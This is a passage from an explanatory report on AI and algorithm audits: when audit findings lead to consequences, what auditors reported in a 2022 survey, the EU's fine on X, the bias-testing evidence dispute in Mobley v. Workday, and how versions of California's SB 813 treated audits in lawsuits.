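A company might reply that the public has no right to approve or reject its objectives. A bookshop needs nobody's permission to recommend novels, and an official who could veto the purpose of any private system would have alarming power over what people publish and build. Hadfield and Clark accept that Western governments must respect the autonomy of private companies when they regulate AI.

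The law already limits private objectives, however. A landlord may not set out to exclude black tenants, for example. The case for scrutiny is stronger where people have less choice. Readers can ignore a bookshop's recommendations, but tenants can't easily avoid software that every landlord in the city uses. Ragnedda and Ruiu think their test is most justified for systems that materially affect areas such as employment, credit, health and policing. A legislature could make private companies in these fields publish their objectives and the alternatives they rejected, without giving any official the power to approve the objectives. If a published objective seemed unacceptable, legislators could ban it for everyone.

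Frontier models fit this approach less well. Building a more capable model may endanger people who never use it, so the public has a strong claim to a say. But such a model has no single purpose to review because its developers, as Hadfield and Clark point out, can't anticipate every use. A legislature could decide whether anyone may build models with particular dangerous abilities, and each hospital, employer or benefits office would have to justify its own use of the models that are permitted.

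## When does an audit finding lead to consequences?

A legislature can ban a harmful system and a housing office can stop using one, but someone has to tell them what is wrong with it. In the hypothetical letting case, the auditor found that black applicants signed leases at a much lower rate than white applicants. Five more things have to happen before that finding helps the applicants.

For an audit finding to have consequences, the auditor has to publish it, or at least send it to someone other than the landlord. The city's housing office, which receives the finding, needs the power to order changes or impose a fine. The landlord has to respond by a deadline, even if only to explain a refusal. Repairing the software protects only future applicants, so the people it has already turned away need a separate remedy, such as compensation or a new viewing. Someone other than the landlord then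 has to retest the software and count leases, because the viewing ratio looked acceptable all along.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of findings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would lead to a repair that someone had checked. In practice, the steps depend on each other. A landlord who expects a fine is probably more likely to answer the auditor's letter than one who doesn't, so a weak housing office can cause later steps to fail as well as its own.

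### What auditors said in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveys people involved in AI auditing. The researchers listed 438 individuals at 189 organisations, received 152 responses and interviewed leading figures. Of the respondents, 56 had personally taken part in an audit.

Most of the auditors (80%) had recommended at least one change that the auditee did not make. An auditor with one rejected suggestion out of 50 would count, so the figure doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignored. The reports from 43 auditors on what they had needed but lacked are more useful.

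| What the auditor lacked | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require specific changes before the system goes into use | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Reports of harm after the system's release | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Permission to publish a report | 37% |
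| Access to the people who built or ran the system | 23% |

Auditors' three most common complaints are about what happens after they find something. Access was less of a problem overall, but 58% of hired outside auditors and 50% of uninvited ones reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, while no auditor working inside a company did.

Findings also tended to stay private. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results, and several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. This secrecy makes findings less likely to lead to changes if companies respond mainly to embarrassment, as 89% of respondents believed. One internal audit lead at a technology company said the surest way to get a problem fixed was to "have the press report on it".

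The survey is small and mostly American, and it predates New York's enforcement of its audit law and the first audits under the Digital Services Act. It describes a market in which audits were largely voluntary and auditees could usually ignore the results without breaking any law.

### Which audits changed something

Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of the 341 academic audits in their sample were often unclear, and that academics rarely attached demands for change to their findings. They also studied selected organisations outside academia, including two news outlets, six civil society groups and three consultancies, and judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup led to regulatory action against Facebook's advertising tools and to the end of a liver transplant algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients.

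Campaigners often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped to reverse A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and to stop the Home Office from using another algorithm to sort visa applications.

It was mostly impossible to see what impact the consultancies had. HireVue said it would stop using facial analysis, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Birhane and colleagues therefore give the consultancy ORCAA little credit for the change.

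They conclude that naming a specific target and making specific demands affect an audit's impact more than its timing or the auditor's contractual position. This is plausible, but their comparison can't show how often each kind of audit succeeds, because they chose prominent organisations, and an investigation that changed nothing is less likely to make a news outlet prominent. A consultant's confidential report may also have led to fixes that no outsider heard about.

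Many of the successes also involved a court or regulator. The journalists' work on Facebook's adverts contributed to a case in which the US Department of Justice made the company stop using one of its audience tools for housing adverts. Under the settlement, a consulting firm, Guidehouse, became an independent reviewer. The department had the power, which the journalists lacked, to require a remedy and a later check. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS was just as prominent, but no comparable order followed for the defendants it had examined.

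No later survey seems to have counted outcomes across so many kinds of audit. The newer evidence comes from particular laws and lawsuits, where researchers can at least see who did what after a finding.

### The fine on X

The Digital Services Act requires a platform with a less than fully positive audit to report within a month what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, and to give reasons for rejecting any of them. X could therefore reject the recommendations of its auditor, FTI, as long as it gave reasons, and FTI had no power to judge whether those reasons were good enough.

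The European Commission does have that power. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act's transparency rules. X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to people whose identity it had not meaningfully checked, which the Commission considered deceptive. Its public archive of adverts was hard to use and left out important information. X also obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

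The audits did not start this case. The Commission opened its formal investigation in December 2023 and published provisional findings in July 2024, months before the platforms published their first audit reports. The audits may have helped officials later, but the Commission's announcement of the fine does not mention them.

An investigation of this kind adds three things to a commissioned audit. The Commission can demand documents and penalise a company that withholds them. It can decide what a vague word such as "deceptive" means for a particular design, a decision that EY's contract with Meta had excluded from the auditor's job. It can also set deadlines. X had 60 working days to explain how it would deal with the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other two problems, and could face further penalties if it did not comply.

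However, the fine came only two years after the case opened, and the breaches concerned transparency, which is easier to judge than whether a recommender system harms teenagers. A yearly audit could still help the Commission decide where to look, but auditors would have to reach conclusions on the most contested duties, and most of them withhold an opinion once an investigation has begun.

### When a company's own tests are evidence

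People who believe a system has harmed them can also go to court, and an audit may be the evidence they need. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how hard that evidence can be to get. The plaintiffs say Workday's software, which helps employers screen job applicants, is more likely to reject people who are black, disabled or over 40.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the plaintiffs when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump has since ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop basing civil rights enforcement on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. A federal agency is therefore less likely to act on an audit that shows unequal selection rates, which makes private lawsuits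 more important.

Workday had tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had also said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning outside the litigation that the tests existed did not waive the privilege.

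A company can advertise that it tests its software while keeping the results from the people who are suing over it. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's corporate clients, advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers for this reason. Legal privilege has a benefit, because if every test could be used against the company that ran it, some companies would stop testing and nobody would find the problem. But a privileged test can't serve as an audit, because only the company learns the results.

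One of the judge's reasons was that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so legislators could weaken companies' claims to secrecy by requiring them to file their results with one. New York's ratios are already public, but they would not have helped with the age claim because the city's audits leave out age.

The plaintiffs couldn't easily run their own test either. In the same order, the judge held that Workday does not control the applicant data of the employers that use its software, so the plaintiffs had to seek it from those employers. Workday did have to hand over reports on its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools. The judge also said that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence of disparate impact, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). CDF, another law firm, still recommends regular, well-documented testing and warns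 that a court may draw its own conclusions if an employer has not kept the relevant records.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Workday failed to get the California-law claims removed from the case in June 2026, and that the court refused it an immediate appeal on the age claims in July. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since the court provisionally let it proceed as a collective action in May 2025. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

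On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group. Its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), argue that employers make the decisions, that each one configures the software differently, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

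Workday argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so comparing rejection rates by age at the two groups of employers, before and after the first group switched the feature on, would be far more informative. An independent auditor with access to the employers' records could make that comparison.

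### Should an audit protect the company?

Under several proposals, a good audit result would instead help a company defend itself against lawsuits. California's SB 813 went furthest. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification of AI, originally sponsored the bill, and the bill's treatment of lawsuits changed repeatedly.

| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit would do in a lawsuit |
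|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, until contrary evidence persuaded it otherwise |
| January 2026 | No protection among the bill's listed provisions |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

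The first version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations, approved by the state's attorney general, certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that this offered "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys a certified system for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't successfully sue either the company or the developer for negligence. The bill's only sanction was that the certifier could lose its approval.

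The bill's author agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption of care, which covered developers but not the companies that used their products. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), from the California Senate Appropriations Committee, gives the wording. The presumption probably protected developers much less than the original defence, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

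Supporters had two main arguments. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set standards and revise them quickly. The second argument was that legal protection would encourage companies to take part in audits by addressing their lawyers' fear of liability. The auditors surveyed in 2022 named cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest barriers, and several interviewees blamed that fear for the reluctance.

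Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of consumers, replied that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard. It argued that the defence would matter mainly when the standard was bad, and that injured people would then lose their rights because of someone else's mistake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself.

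Both sides can be right about the incentives, so whether certification helps victims depends on how much safer the audits make the product. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of causing $20 million of injuries, and injured people who sue win half the time. On average, the developer pays $1 million a year and its victims bear the other $1 million. If a certificate cuts the victims' chance of winning to 30%, the developer saves $400,000 a year, which could easily cover the cost of an audit. But the victims now bear $1.4 million a year, so they are better off only if the audit also reduces the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to below about 7%.

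A thorough audit might reduce accidents, but a narrow one might not reduce them at all and would still give the developer the full legal benefit.

SB 813 stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different kind of legal protection and expected similar bills in two other states. By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) included no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that this version lacked "clear incentives". It had also opposed the earlier version, despite the promised protection, partly because it thought industry would have too little say in the certifying bodies.

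The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit. The state has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving verifiers. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive.

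That wording means that the audit took place, not that the company passed it. A developer could cite an audit to show that it had been careful, and an injured person could cite the same audit to show that the developer knew about a problem and didn't fix it. Companies that fear the second use may not take part, especially since participation is voluntary. Connecticut's pilot offers participants somewhat more because it gives them partial protection in court.

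A legislature that wanted to offer stronger protection could limit it to the harm and the version of the system that the auditor tested. A certificate that a companion chatbot responds safely to suicidal users would then help its developer defend against a claim about a suicide, but not against a claim about fraud, and not after a major update. The legislature could also withdraw the protection from any company that had received a warning and done nothing, such as the self-driving car company.
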